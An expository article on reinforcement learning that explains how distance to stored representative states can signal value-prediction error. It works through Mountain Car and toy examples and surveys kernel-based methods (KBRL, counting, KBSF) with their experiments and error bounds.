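# Distance to representative states as an error signal in reinforcement learning

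## States, values and what "error" means here

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent controlling a robot arm or a car can face infinitely many situations, so it cannot try each one. Some methods therefore store a small set of situations, called representative states, and treat any other situation like the nearest stored one. The larger the distance to that state, the less reason there is to trust the agent's predictions, so the distance serves as a rough warning that they may be wrong.

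### A car in a valley

The running example is *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem from Gymnasium, a software library of simulated environments. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it first has to back up the left slope to gain momentum.

The *state* is everything about the present that matters for what happens next. Here it is two numbers: a position $x$ between −1.2 and 0.6, and a speed $v$ between −0.07 and 0.07, negative when the car rolls left. Position alone would not do, because a car at −0.5 that is standing still and a car at −0.5 that is already rolling end up in different places. The *action* $a$ is one of three: push left (−1), coast (0) or push right (+1). Each time step then works out as

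$$v' = v + 0.001\,a - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x' = x + v'.$$

If a car at rest at position −0.5 pushes right, one step later it has barely moved and its speed is about 0.0008. The *reward* is −1 for every step until the car reaches position 0.5, so the agent does best by getting there quickly.

A problem of this form is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a rule for rewards, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The car's movements involve no chance, but the definition allows for it. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning on Representative States* (Kveton and Theocharous, 2012) used $\gamma = 0.99$ for this same problem, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

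A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. A car that needs $N$ more steps to reach the flag has the value $-(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$, which is −9.6 for ten steps and −63.4 for a hundred. A car that never arrives has the value −100, ignoring Gymnasium's 200-step limit on each attempt.

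The values of neighbouring moments have to fit together, and the *Bellman equation* states how. For the best possible policy it reads

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V^*(s') \,\Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. In words, a state is worth the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The car that is 100 steps from the flag moves to a state 99 steps away, which is worth −63.03, and −1 + 0.99 × (−63.03) gives −63.4 again. Most methods for finding good policies repeat this calculation until the values stop changing.

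### Standing in for states the agent has never visited

If there were only a few hundred states, the agent could keep a table with one value for each. But the car's position and speed are continuous, so the agent will almost never encounter exactly the same state twice. What it learns about one state is useful only if it carries over to others.

Dividing each variable into ten intervals gives a manageable 100 cells for the car, but 10,000 for a problem with four variables and $10^{64}$ for the 64-variable image-browsing task that Kveton and Theocharous also tackled. No agent can visit $10^{64}$ cells, so it makes sense to use memory only for the parts of the state space that contain data.

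A *representative state* is one of a small set of stored states that stands for the states near it. "Near" requires a distance, and the raw numbers make a poor one, since going from standstill to top speed (0.07) would count as much as creeping forward by 0.07. In what follows both variables are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is ordinary straight-line distance between the rescaled points. Take three representatives, picked by hand for illustration:

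| Representative state | Position | Speed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley floor, at rest | −0.48 | 0 | (0.4, 0.5) |
| Left slope, at rest | −0.84 | 0 | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Right slope, climbing | 0.06 | 0.042 | (0.7, 0.8) |

Suppose the car is at position −0.372 with speed 0.0112, which rescales to (0.46, 0.58). The valley-floor representative is 0.10 away, the left-slope one 0.27 and the right-slope one 0.33. This state's *nearest-representative distance* is therefore 0.10.

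A *neighbourhood* is the region that a representative stands for, and the literature defines it in two ways. Kveton and Theocharous map every state to its closest representative, so neighbourhoods cover the space without overlapping. For cars at rest, the border between the left-slope and valley-floor neighbourhoods is at position −0.66. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, instead draw a ball of fixed radius around each representative. These balls can overlap, and an observation that falls in several of them updates them all. With a radius of 0.15, the example car lies only in the valley-floor ball.

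The *cover radius* is the largest distance from any sampled state to its nearest representative. If the state in the agent's log farthest from its nearest representative is a car crossing the valley floor at speed 0.035, the cover radius is 0.25. The cover radius describes only the logged states, and a new state can lie much farther from every representative. Shah and Xie make the stronger requirement that every possible state, visited or not, lie within the chosen radius of a centre, and their algorithm needs data from every ball.

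A *kernel* is a function that gives nearby states more weight than distant ones, and its *width* sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$ for distance $d$ and width $\sigma$. The weights are then normalized to add up to 1. At width 0.1, the valley-floor representative supplies 95% of the example car's predicted value. At width 0.3, its share drops to 44%, and the representatives on the two slopes supply the rest.

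The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose the value function has $L = 40$ around the valley floor. Then two states there that are 0.10 apart differ in value by at most 4.

### Own error plus L times distance

These definitions are enough for the central idea. Let $s$ be a new state, $z$ its nearest representative, $d$ the distance between them, $V$ the true value function and $\hat V(z)$ the value that the agent has stored for $z$. The agent copies $\hat V(z)$ as its prediction for $s$. Adding and subtracting $V(z)$, and then applying the triangle inequality (the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes), gives

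$$
\begin{aligned}
|V(s) - \hat V(z)| &= |V(s) - V(z) + V(z) - \hat V(z)| \\
&\le |V(s) - V(z)| + |V(z) - \hat V(z)| \\
&\le L\,d + \text{(own error of } z\text{)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the true value of the valley floor is −63.4 and the agent has stored −61, so the error there is 2.4. The agent also predicts −61 for the example car, which is at distance 0.10. That prediction is off by at most 2.4 + 40 × 0.10 = 6.4, so the car's true value lies between −67.4 and −54.6.

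The same argument applies to a kernel average. Each representative contributes its own error plus $L$ times its distance, in proportion to its weight. For the example car, the weighted average distance is 0.11 at width 0.1 and 0.21 at width 0.3, so the wider kernel roughly doubles the distance term, from 4.3 to 8.4. But it also averages over more stored values, which can smooth out noise in any one of them.

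The actual error may be far below the bound, since a distant state can happen to have exactly the same value as its representative. A small distance also does not guarantee a good prediction, because $z$'s own error still counts in full at $d = 0$, and the agent usually cannot observe that error directly.

All of this also requires a finite $L$. *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation* (2021) assumes a finite constant for the optimal action values (the value of taking a given action first and acting optimally afterwards), and Kveton and Theocharous assume one for all value functions. Sufficiently smooth rewards, movements and policies can guarantee one, under a condition restated in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023). Strictly speaking, the mountain car has none, because steps come in whole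 numbers and its optimal value function therefore changes in jumps. Two cars may need 100 and 101 steps however close together they are, and their values then differ by 0.37. A figure like $L = 40$ can at best describe the average slope over distances such as 0.10, which is probably good enough for a warning signal but is not a guarantee.

### Compression error, estimation error and danger

A value can be wrong in two quite different ways, and neither is the same as the agent being in danger. Reading a large distance simply as "the agent is wrong here" misses these distinctions.

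*Compression error* comes from replacing many sampled states with a few representatives. Kveton and Theocharous trained on 50 to 500 attempts at the mountain-car problem, each 300 steps long, which gives about 15,000 to 150,000 transitions. Grouping that many transitions into a few neighbourhoods forces states with different values to share one estimate, and more data would not help unless the agent also added representatives. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) treats this error as something a designer can tune, since a looser standard for calling two states similar gives a smaller model but a larger error.

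*Estimation error* comes from having too few samples, or samples that are too noisy. Adding representatives does not remove it and can make it worse. If 15,000 transitions are spread evenly over 100 neighbourhoods and three actions, each combination of neighbourhood and action gets 50 samples. With 10,000 neighbourhoods, at least half of the combinations get none.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction. Grouping states too coarsely can make the best policy impossible to represent, while grouping them too finely leaves the agent with more groups than it can learn about in a limited number of training steps. The 2021 nearest-neighbour paper quantifies the trade-off. Over $K$ attempts of $H$ steps, its algorithm's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most $H N(\epsilon) + 2\epsilon L K H$,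 where $N(\epsilon)$ is the number of neighbourhoods of radius $\epsilon$ needed to cover the space. The first term is the loss from having to learn about each neighbourhood, and it shrinks as the radius grows. The second is the loss from copying values across a neighbourhood, which grows with the radius and, like the bound above, is proportional to $L$ times a distance.

Reducing both errors together takes a lot of data. Shah and Xie analyse the bias from nearest-neighbour averaging separately from the statistical error of a finite log. They find that the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ with $m$ state variables grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{m+3}$, provided that random driving reaches all parts of the space reasonably often. For a two-variable problem, halving the error then takes about 32 times as much data. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs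 at least about 16 times as much.

Some published bounds cover only one of the two errors. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Precup and Pineau, 2016) bounds only the compression error. The bound is on the gap between the values from a compressed model, kernel-based stochastic factorization (KBSF), and those from the full model it compresses, kernel-based reinforcement learning (KBRL), with both computed from the same transitions. A poor log makes both models inaccurate, but the gap between their values can still be small.

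*Danger* depends on what happens to the car, whatever the agent predicts. Take a car at position −1.164 rolling left at speed 0.0336. Its nearest representative is the one on the left slope, at distance 0.30, which is outside the cover radius of 0.25. Suppose the log has no data from this region. Then the estimation error may be large, because the agent has nothing to base its estimate on. The compression error may still be small, because the bound that Barreto and colleagues prove depends on how far the *sampled* states lie from their representatives, and so holds at every state, including this one. The car is also in no danger. It hits the left-hand wall within two steps, even if it pushes right, and Gymnasium's wall only sets its speed to zero. From there, pushing steadily right takes it to the flag in about 40 steps, so this state is better than being on the valley floor.

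The kernel weights don't show that the agent is guessing. At width 0.1, the left-slope representative receives over 99% of the weight in this corner, more than the valley floor received for the well-covered car earlier. All the raw weights here are tiny, but dividing by their sum removes that information. To detect that it is guessing, the agent has to keep the distance to the representative as well as the weights.

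If the wall were a cliff, the log, the representatives and the distance of 0.30 would stay the same, but the car would be two steps from a fall that no action could prevent. If the agent had recorded earlier falls and kept this state as a representative, the distance would be zero and the prediction could be excellent, but the car would still fall. If falling ends the attempt, with the usual −1 per step and no further penalty, the state is worth −1.99, compared with −63.4 for the valley floor, so an agent that maximises value would head for the edge. A rule that hands control to a trusted backup controller whenever the distance is large would step in needlessly at the wall and fail to step in at a cliff edge with representatives nearby.

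## Building a small decision model on representative states

The bound above takes the value stored at each representative state as given, but an agent still has to compute those values. It can do so by turning its log of past transitions into a small Markov decision process whose states are the representatives. The methods for this developed from an older method that keeps every transition.

### One state for every recorded transition

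The older method is kernel-based reinforcement learning (KBRL), from *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Ormoneit and Sen (2002). It starts from a log of $n$ transitions. Transition $i$ records that the agent was in state $s_i$, took action $a_i$, received reward $r_i$ and ended up in state $s'_i$. To predict what action $a$ would do in some state $s$, KBRL takes all the transitions in which the agent chose $a$ and weights each one by how close its start is to $s$:

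$$w_i(s,a) = \frac{g(d(s,s_i))}{\sum_{j:\,a_j=a} g(d(s,s_j))},$$

where $d$ is the distance and $g$ the kernel. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. KBRL treats action $a$ in state $s$ as a jump that lands exactly on the recorded end state $s'_i$, with reward $r_i$, with probability $w_i(s,a)$. The reasoning is that $a$ once led from $s_i$ to $s'_i$, and the closer $s$ is to $s_i$, the more likely a similar move becomes.

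Every jump lands on a recorded end state, so the model is closed: it has $n$ states, and planning needs only their values. These satisfy the Bellman equation

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} w_i(s,a)\,\big[r_i + \gamma V(s'_i)\big].$$

KBRL sets the values to zero, recomputes them with this formula, and repeats until they stop changing. The same formula then gives a value for any state, including states the agent has never visited.

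A toy problem shows the steps. Let the state be a single number, let there be one action, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The log has four transitions:

| Start | End | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

If we trust the log completely, we can calculate the values directly. State 0.9 earns 1 per step forever, so it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. State 0.7 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, state 0.3 is worth 9 and state 0.1 is worth 8.1.

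KBRL gets close to this. With the exponential kernel $g(d) = \exp(-d/0.1)$, the transition that starts at 0.3 receives 86% of the weight for state 0.3. The one that starts at 0.1 receives 12%, and the two on the right share the remaining 2%. So in the model, an agent at 0.3 usually moves to 0.7 but sometimes stays at 0.3. Solving the model gives values of 8.86 for state 0.3, 9.95 for state 0.7 and 9.97 for state 0.9.

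Ormoneit and Sen proved that the probability of this procedure choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero as the number of transitions for every action grows without limit, provided the kernel width shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof assumes that the transitions' start states are spread uniformly over the state space, but an agent that collects data by driving around does not sample states uniformly. The number of transitions needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ormoneit and Sen also found that value estimates from finite logs are biased, typically more than in a comparable regression problem.

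More data improves the model but increases the computation needed to solve it. Each transition belongs to exactly one action, so updating one state means going through all $n$ transitions. Updating all $n$ states once, called a sweep, therefore takes on the order of $n^2$ multiplications, or 22.5 billion for a mountain-car log of 150,000 transitions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error by 1%, so reducing it to a hundredth of its initial size can take about 460 sweeps.

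### Counting moves between representatives

Kveton and Theocharous reduce the cost by replacing states with their nearest representatives. They first choose $k$ representatives, then map the start and the end of every transition to the closest one. What remains is counting. Let $n^a_z$ be the number of transitions with action $a$ that start in the neighbourhood of representative $z$, and let $n^a_{zz'}$ be the number of those that end in the neighbourhood of $z'$. The small model has the transition probabilities and rewards

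$$\hat p^a_{zz'} = \frac{n^a_{zz'}}{n^a_z}, \qquad \hat r^a_z = \text{mean reward of those } n^a_z \text{ transitions},$$

and the value of any state $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_z w_z(s,a)\Big[\hat r^a_z + \gamma \sum_{z'} \hat p^a_{zz'} V(z')\Big].$$

The weight $w_z(s,a)$ is proportional to $n^a_z\, g(d(s,z))$, and again the weights add up to 1. Representatives with more data therefore count for more. If the agent has never tried $a$ near $z$, the weight of $z$ is zero and the other representatives share all the weight, however far they are from $s$.

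Take representatives at 0.2 and 0.8 for the toy problem. Two transitions start near 0.2. One of them ends at 0.3, which is still near 0.2, and the other ends at 0.7, which is near 0.8. So the model moves from 0.2 to 0.8 with probability ½ and otherwise stays, with reward 0. Both transitions that start near 0.8 also end there, with reward 1. If the kernel is narrow enough for each state to depend only on its nearest representative (a Gaussian of width 0.1 is), the two values are

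$$
\begin{aligned}
V(0.8) &= 1 + 0.9\,V(0.8) &&\Rightarrow\; V(0.8) = 10,\\
V(0.2) &= 0 + 0.9\big[\tfrac12 V(0.2) + \tfrac12 \cdot 10\big] &&\Rightarrow\; V(0.2) = 4.5/0.55 \approx 8.2.
\end{aligned}
$$

States 0.1 and 0.3 now share the value 8.18. This is off by only 0.08 for state 0.1, but by 0.82 for state 0.3, which is worth 9 according to the log. Both states are exactly 0.1 from their representative, so the same distance comes with a tenfold difference in error. This compression error arises because an agent at 0.3 moves straight to the rewarding side in the log, while the small model mixes that move with the slower one from 0.1.

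Using representatives takes much less computation than KBRL. Mapping the log to representatives takes on the order of $kn$ operations. Each round of policy iteration, which computes the values of the current policy and then improves the policy, takes about $k^3$. In their mountain-car experiment, Kveton and Theocharous had about 130,000 transitions and up to 1,024 representatives. At that size, the mapping takes roughly 130 million distance calculations and each round takes roughly a billion operations, compared with 17 billion for a single KBRL sweep. The whole computation took less than three minutes.

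Pure counting produces an unstable model when $k$ approaches $n$, because each transition counts toward only one representative and many representatives have a single transition or none. Kveton and Theocharous therefore smooth the counts by letting each transition contribute to every representative within a cut-off distance, with Gaussian weights. All of their published results use this smoothed version, so they provide little evidence of how well pure counting performs.

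### Soft assignment and swapped factors

Kernel-based stochastic factorization (KBSF), which Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2011) introduced, makes every assignment soft from the start. It rests on a fact about transition matrices. Call a matrix stochastic if its entries are not negative and each row adds up to 1. Suppose an $n \times n$ transition matrix $P$ is the product of two stochastic matrices,

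$$P = DK, \qquad D \text{ of size } n \times k, \quad K \text{ of size } k \times n.$$

Row $i$ of $D$ then gives the probabilities of moving from sampled state $i$ to each of $k$ intermediate states, and the rows of $K$ give the probabilities of moving back from those to the sampled states. Each step of $P$ is a two-stage trip: sampled state, intermediate state, sampled state. Starting the same trip at the other end gives the sequence intermediate, sampled, intermediate, and its matrix is

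$$\bar P = KD,$$

which is only $k \times k$. The small matrix keeps some of the structure of the large one. For example, for every set of states that the process can never leave once inside, and within which it keeps returning to each state, $KD$ has a matching set.

Finding an exact factorization can cost more than solving the original problem. Barreto and colleagues avoid the search by filling in both matrices with kernel weights and accepting that $DK$ only approximates KBRL's matrix. The intermediate states are the representatives. For each action $a$, and with only the transitions for that action,

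$$K^a_{zi} = \frac{g(d(z,s_i))}{\sum_{j} g(d(z,s_j))}, \qquad D^a_{iz} = \frac{\bar g(d(s'_i,z))}{\sum_{y} \bar g(d(s'_i,y))}.$$

Each row of $K$ weights the recorded transitions for an agent at representative $z$, as in KBRL. Each row of $D$ weights the representatives by how close they are to the state where a recorded transition ended. The kernels $g$ and $\bar g$ can have different widths. The small model has transition matrix $\bar P^a = K^a D^a$ and rewards $\bar r^a_z = \sum_i K^a_{zi} r_i$. Any standard method can solve it without computing the large matrix $DK$.

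Building the model takes on the order of $nk^2$ operations. Each sweep then takes $k^2$ operations per action, regardless of the length of the log. With a million transitions and 200 representatives, building the model takes about 40 billion operations, or 4% of one KBRL sweep. Counting takes even fewer, because each transition ends in one neighbourhood and no sum over representatives is needed.

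KBSF also simplifies the choice of action by estimating the value of a state between several representatives as the average of the best action's value at each one. Averaging the values of each action first and then choosing the best action would be closer to KBRL, but would require going through all the transitions in every sweep. An average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, so KBSF's estimate tends to be optimistic. For example, if the best action is to push left at one representative and right at another, the estimate for a state between them combines the values of both actions, although the agent can take only one.

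Barreto and colleagues show that counting is a special case of the same scheme. As the width of $\bar g$ shrinks towards zero, each row of $D$ puts all its weight on the nearest representative. In $K$, the counting method also replaces each recorded start by its nearest representative before measuring the distance. Narrowing $g$ without this replacement would generally leave only the single closest transition instead of an average over the neighbourhood. For the toy problem the two matrices come out as

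$$
K = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
KD = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},
$$

and $KD$ contains the same probabilities that counting gave. With soft weights from the exponential kernel of width 0.1, the first row of $KD$ becomes 0.495 and 0.505 and the second becomes 0.004 and 0.996. The values of the two representatives change slightly, to 8.1 and 9.8.

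### How normalisation hides distance

We can query the toy models at state 5.0, although no transition starts or ends near it. Its nearest representative, 0.8, is 4.2 away, which is 42 times the largest distance between a recorded state and its representative. The counting model still returns 10 for this state.

| State | Distance to nearest representative | Log followed exactly | KBRL | Counting | KBSF |
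|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.18 | 8.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 9.00 | 8.86 | 8.18 | 8.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 10.00 | 9.95 | 10.00 | 9.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 9.83 |
| 5.0 | 4.2 | no data | 9.97 | 10.00 | 9.83 |

State 5.0 gets a high value because of the division that makes the weights add up to 1, as does the car in the far-left corner of the valley. Compression is not the cause, since KBRL has no representatives and also gives state 5.0 a high value. State 5.0 is 4.1 farther than state 0.9 from every recorded start and every representative. With the exponential kernel, this extra distance shrinks every raw weight by the same factor, which the division cancels, so the two states get exactly the same weights and value. Before the division, the kernel value for representative 0.8 is 0.37 at state 0.9 and about $6 \times 10^{-19}$ at state 5.0.

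A Gaussian kernel behaves even worse, because the nearest representative's share of the weight grows as the state moves away from the data. At width 0.1 the raw kernel value at 5.0 is around $10^{-383}$, too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. A program that uses the raw values would divide zero by zero and return an error, which at least serves as a warning. A program that rescales the exponents first returns 10 without a warning.

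Both groups assume that the state variables have been rescaled to a bounded range, and a state like 5.0 would violate that assumption. But the same thing can happen inside the range, wherever there is a large gap between representative states, and with many state variables such gaps make up most of the range.

A kernel that drops to exactly zero beyond some radius would reveal when a state is far from every representative state, because there would be no weights to normalise. Barreto and colleagues assume a kernel that is positive everywhere so that the weights are always defined. This guarantees an answer in every state, but it also removes the sign that no nearby representative state supports that answer. Their larger experiments do cut the kernel off, but after a fixed number of nearest neighbours instead of at a fixed distance, so those neighbours share all the weight however far away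 they are.

The program has already computed the distance, so reading it off separately before normalising takes almost no extra computation. In *On-line Reinforcement Learning Using Incremental Kernel-Based Stochastic Factorization*, Barreto, Precup and Pineau use a distance test to decide when the model needs another representative state. They add one whenever the raw kernel value is below 0.01 for all existing representatives, which for an exponential kernel of width 1 means a distance of more than 4.6 from each.

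The distance to a representative does not measure how much data supports it. A state can be close to a representative whose row of $K$ is estimated from only two distant transitions. Normalising hides this too, but the information is in the denominator, $\sum_j g(d(z,s_j))$, which is large if many transitions for that action start near $z$ and tiny if none do. An agent that stores this sum for each representative and action has a rough indicator of estimation error to use alongside the distance to the representative.

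### Results with fixed representatives

The experiments test whether a small model still leads to good decisions. They measure rewards, success rates and computing time. They do not test whether predictions get worse with distance from the representative states, so they are stronger evidence for the models than for distance as a warning signal.

Kveton and Theocharous collected data with random actions and averaged their results over 50 runs. With 1,024 representatives, their mountain car reached the goal in 69 steps. On Acrobot, in which a two-link robot must swing its tip to a given height, the agent needed more than 800 steps with the fewest representatives and 117 with 1,024. In the 64-variable image-browsing task, the agent requests images that are either more similar or less similar to the current one and earns a reward for each picture of an aeroplane. It collected a discounted reward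 of 46.4, compared with 18.8 for a rule that requests similar images after every aeroplane and 8.6 for random choices. Its reward was 12% higher than that of fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a regression model (here a single decision tree) to the action values. Larger ensembles of trees might have done as well as the agent, but would have needed far more time.

Barreto and colleagues ran KBSF on a wider range of tasks, all of them simulated:

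| Task | State variables | Transitions | Representatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle world | 2 | 8,000 | 100 | About the same reward as KBRL |
| One pole | 4 | 50,000 | 30 | 90% success |
| Two poles | 6 | 1,000,000 | 200 | Over 80% success |
| HIV drug scheduling | 6 | 60,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 | Worse than the best tree ensemble, better when 15 models voted |
| Epilepsy suppression | 5 | 500,000 | 50,000 | Better than the best fixed stimulation rate |
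| Helicopter hovering | 12 | Collected during learning | 500 | 2.25 times as many steps as SARSA before crashing |

*Puddle world* is the only one of these tasks with a direct comparison to KBRL. The agent has to cross a square to a goal worth +5 while avoiding two puddles. A step that ends inside a puddle brings a penalty of 10 times the distance to the puddle's nearest edge. The researchers collected 8,000 random transitions, grouped the end states into clusters with k-means and put a representative at the centre of each cluster. They then tested the policies from 13 starting points around the puddles. With 100 representatives, KBSF did about as well as KBRL did with all 8,000 states, with 99.58% less computation. They tried several kernel widths and reported the best combination for each model size. This choice matters because the width had a large effect. KBRL's average reward was 3.0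 at widths 0.01 and 0.1, but only 1.5 at width 1.

*Pole balancing* requires pushing a cart back and forth so that the poles hinged to it stay upright for one simulated minute. The tests started from 81 states, some with two poles falling in opposite directions. They compared KBSF with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which used the same data and fitted the value function as a weighted sum of kernels centred on the same representatives. LSPI never balanced the single pole in more than 60% of the tests, while KBSF reached 90% with only 30 representatives. Both methods had the same representatives, so the difference must come from how they use them. For two poles, KBSF computed a policy in under seven minutes, while Barreto and colleagues estimate that KBRL would have needed more than six months.

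KBSF was less successful at *HIV drug scheduling*. Every five days the agent chooses one of four drug combinations (none, either of two drug types, or both) for a simulated patient, to keep the virus down with as few drugs as possible. The data came from 30 simulated patients over 1,000 days, repeated for ten rounds with steadily updated policies. The researchers picked the representatives at random from the sampled states. Increasing the number of representatives from 2,000 to 10,000 hardly changed the results and sometimes made them slightly worse. Even with 10,000, KBSF did not match fitted Q-iteration with its best ensemble of trees, although it was 20 times faster.

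Using five times as many random representatives put the typical sampled state closer to its nearest one but did not improve the decisions, so a shorter distance does not guarantee better decisions. One likely reason is that, to save time, each representative used only the two nearest recorded transitions for each action, which would make its estimates noisy however many representatives there were. The researchers then trained several models on the same data, each with its own random representatives, and let them vote on every action. Five models matched the best tree ensemble and fifteen clearly beat it. This fits the explanation, because voting averages out noise without bringing any state closer to a representative. Even thirty models were faster than the quickest tree ensemble tested.

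*Epilepsy suppression* uses a simulator built from recordings of rat brain slices. At each step the agent decides whether to apply an electrical pulse, and it receives a penalty of 1 for each pulse and 10, 20 or 40 for a seizure. KBSF's policies were better than stimulation at a fixed 1 Hz, the most efficient fixed rate known from the clinical literature. Fitted Q-iteration with its most detailed trees also beat 1 Hz, but took at least 100 times as long as KBSF. LSPI did badly, but it had only 50 representatives to KBSF's 50,000 because more would have made it too slow.

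KBSF needed one representative state for every ten transitions in the epilepsy task, but only one for every 5,000 in the two-pole task. Barreto and colleagues attribute this to rougher dynamics in the epilepsy task, where nearby states often do not lead to nearby outcomes as they do in the pole tasks. The same distance to a representative state is therefore a much weaker reason to trust the model in the epilepsy task.

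*Helicopter hovering* tested KBSF while the agent was still learning. The simulator is based on recorded flights of a real model helicopter, and the agent has to keep the helicopter close to a fixed point by choosing among 256 control settings. The agent acted purely at random for the first 50,000 transitions. The researchers used these transitions to place 500 representatives and never added any more. After every further 50,000 transitions, they updated the model and made the agent's actions less random. They compared KBSF with SARSA, a standard method that adjusts its value estimates after each step without building a model, and had chosen the 256 settings to suit SARSA. After about 70,000 flights, both methods had levelled off, and KBSF kept the helicopter in the air 2.25 times as long as SARSA with only slightly more computation per step.

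Both agents still crashed, though the aim was to compare the two methods, not to fly as well as possible. But the fixed representatives may have limited KBSF's performance. They came from flights under random control, and an agent that has learned to fly for longer can reach states those flights never did. In such states KBSF would still average over the four nearest representatives and return a value, with no indication that they were far away. Logging the distance to the nearest representative during the later flights would have shown how often this happened.

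## How distance bounds the error in predicted value

Two theorems limit how far a small model's values can differ from those of KBRL, and both limits shrink as the distance between the sampled states and their representatives shrinks. These theorems are the main theoretical support for using distance as a warning, but the limits are far too loose to serve as error bars.

### One step of error, then a geometric sum

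Kveton and Theocharous compare two ways of updating values. Let $T$ be one KBRL sweep, and let $\tilde T$ be the same sweep after replacing every recorded start and end state by its nearest representative. Repeating $T$ leads to KBRL's values $\hat V$, and repeating $\tilde T$ leads to the small model's values $\tilde V$. Their Proposition 2 states that for every state $s$

$$|\hat V(s) - \tilde V(s)| \;\le\; \frac{d_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{L_\sigma}{\Delta}\, r_{\max} + \gamma\left(L_V + \frac{L_\sigma}{\Delta}\, V_{\max}\right)\right].$$

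Here $d_{\max}$ is the cover radius, $r_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the largest reward and value, and $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the value functions. $L_\sigma$ is the steepest slope of a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$. $\Delta = \exp(-1/(2\sigma^2))$ is the kernel's smallest value, because Kveton and Theocharous rescale the state space so that no two states are more than 1 apart.

The proof begins with a single sweep. Suppose both updates start from the same values. Moving the recorded states to their representatives then changes the result in two ways:

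- *The weights change.* Each recorded start moves by at most $d_{\max}$, so each raw kernel value changes by at most $L_\sigma d_{\max}$. The sum of the raw values is at least $\Delta$ times the number of transitions, so after normalising, the weights change by at most $(L_\sigma/\Delta)\,d_{\max}$ in total. These weights multiply rewards of up to $r_{\max}$ and values of up to $V_{\max}$.
- *The end states change.* Each recorded end state also moves by at most $d_{\max}$, which changes its value by at most $L_V d_{\max}$.

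Adding these up gives the one-step error $\varepsilon$, which is $d_{\max}$ times the square bracket.

The next part of the proof follows the error over many sweeps. Let $e_n$ be the largest difference between the two sets of values after $n$ sweeps. Adding and subtracting $\tilde T \hat V_{n-1}$ gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
e_n &\le \max_s|\tilde T\tilde V_{n-1} - \tilde T\hat V_{n-1}| + \max_s|\tilde T\hat V_{n-1} - T\hat V_{n-1}| \\
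&\le \gamma\, e_{n-1} + \varepsilon .
\end{aligned}
$$

Each update multiplies the old error by at most $\gamma$, because it averages the old values and then discounts them. If the exact and approximate updates start from the same values, and each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the total error is at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A one-step error of 0.1 can grow to 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and to 10 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

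### Putting numbers into the bound

In one example, the kernel width is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, rewards are between 0 and 1, the maximum value is 10, the value slope is 10 and the cover radius is 0.1. Then $L_\sigma \approx 1.21$ and $\Delta = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so $L_\sigma/\Delta \approx 9$. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.1/0.1 = 1.

| Source of error | Contribution to the bound |
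|---|---|
| Changed weights on the rewards | 9.0 |
| Changed end states | 9.0 |
| Changed weights on the values | 80.7 |
| Total | 98.6 |

Both models' values lie between 0 and 10, so they cannot differ by more than 10, but the bound is ten times that. Only 9.0 of the bound, the term for changed end states, reflects the intuition that nearby states have similar values. The rest comes from the kernel weights.

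For a fixed kernel width, the bound is proportional to the cover radius. It falls below 10 at a radius of about 0.01 and reaches about 1 at a radius of 0.001. But using discs of radius 0.001 to cover a two-variable square with a diagonal of 1 takes at least 159,000 representatives. That is more than the roughly 130,000 transitions in the mountain-car experiment, so the representatives would not compress the data.

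With narrower kernels the bound becomes too large to be useful. At width 0.1, $\Delta$ is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and the bound at radius 0.1 is about $3 \times 10^{23}$. The bound is this large because $\Delta$ is calculated for the worst possible log, in which every transition lies at the opposite end of the state space from the state in question. In a real log some transitions are usually much closer, so the sum of the raw weights is far larger than in that worst case.

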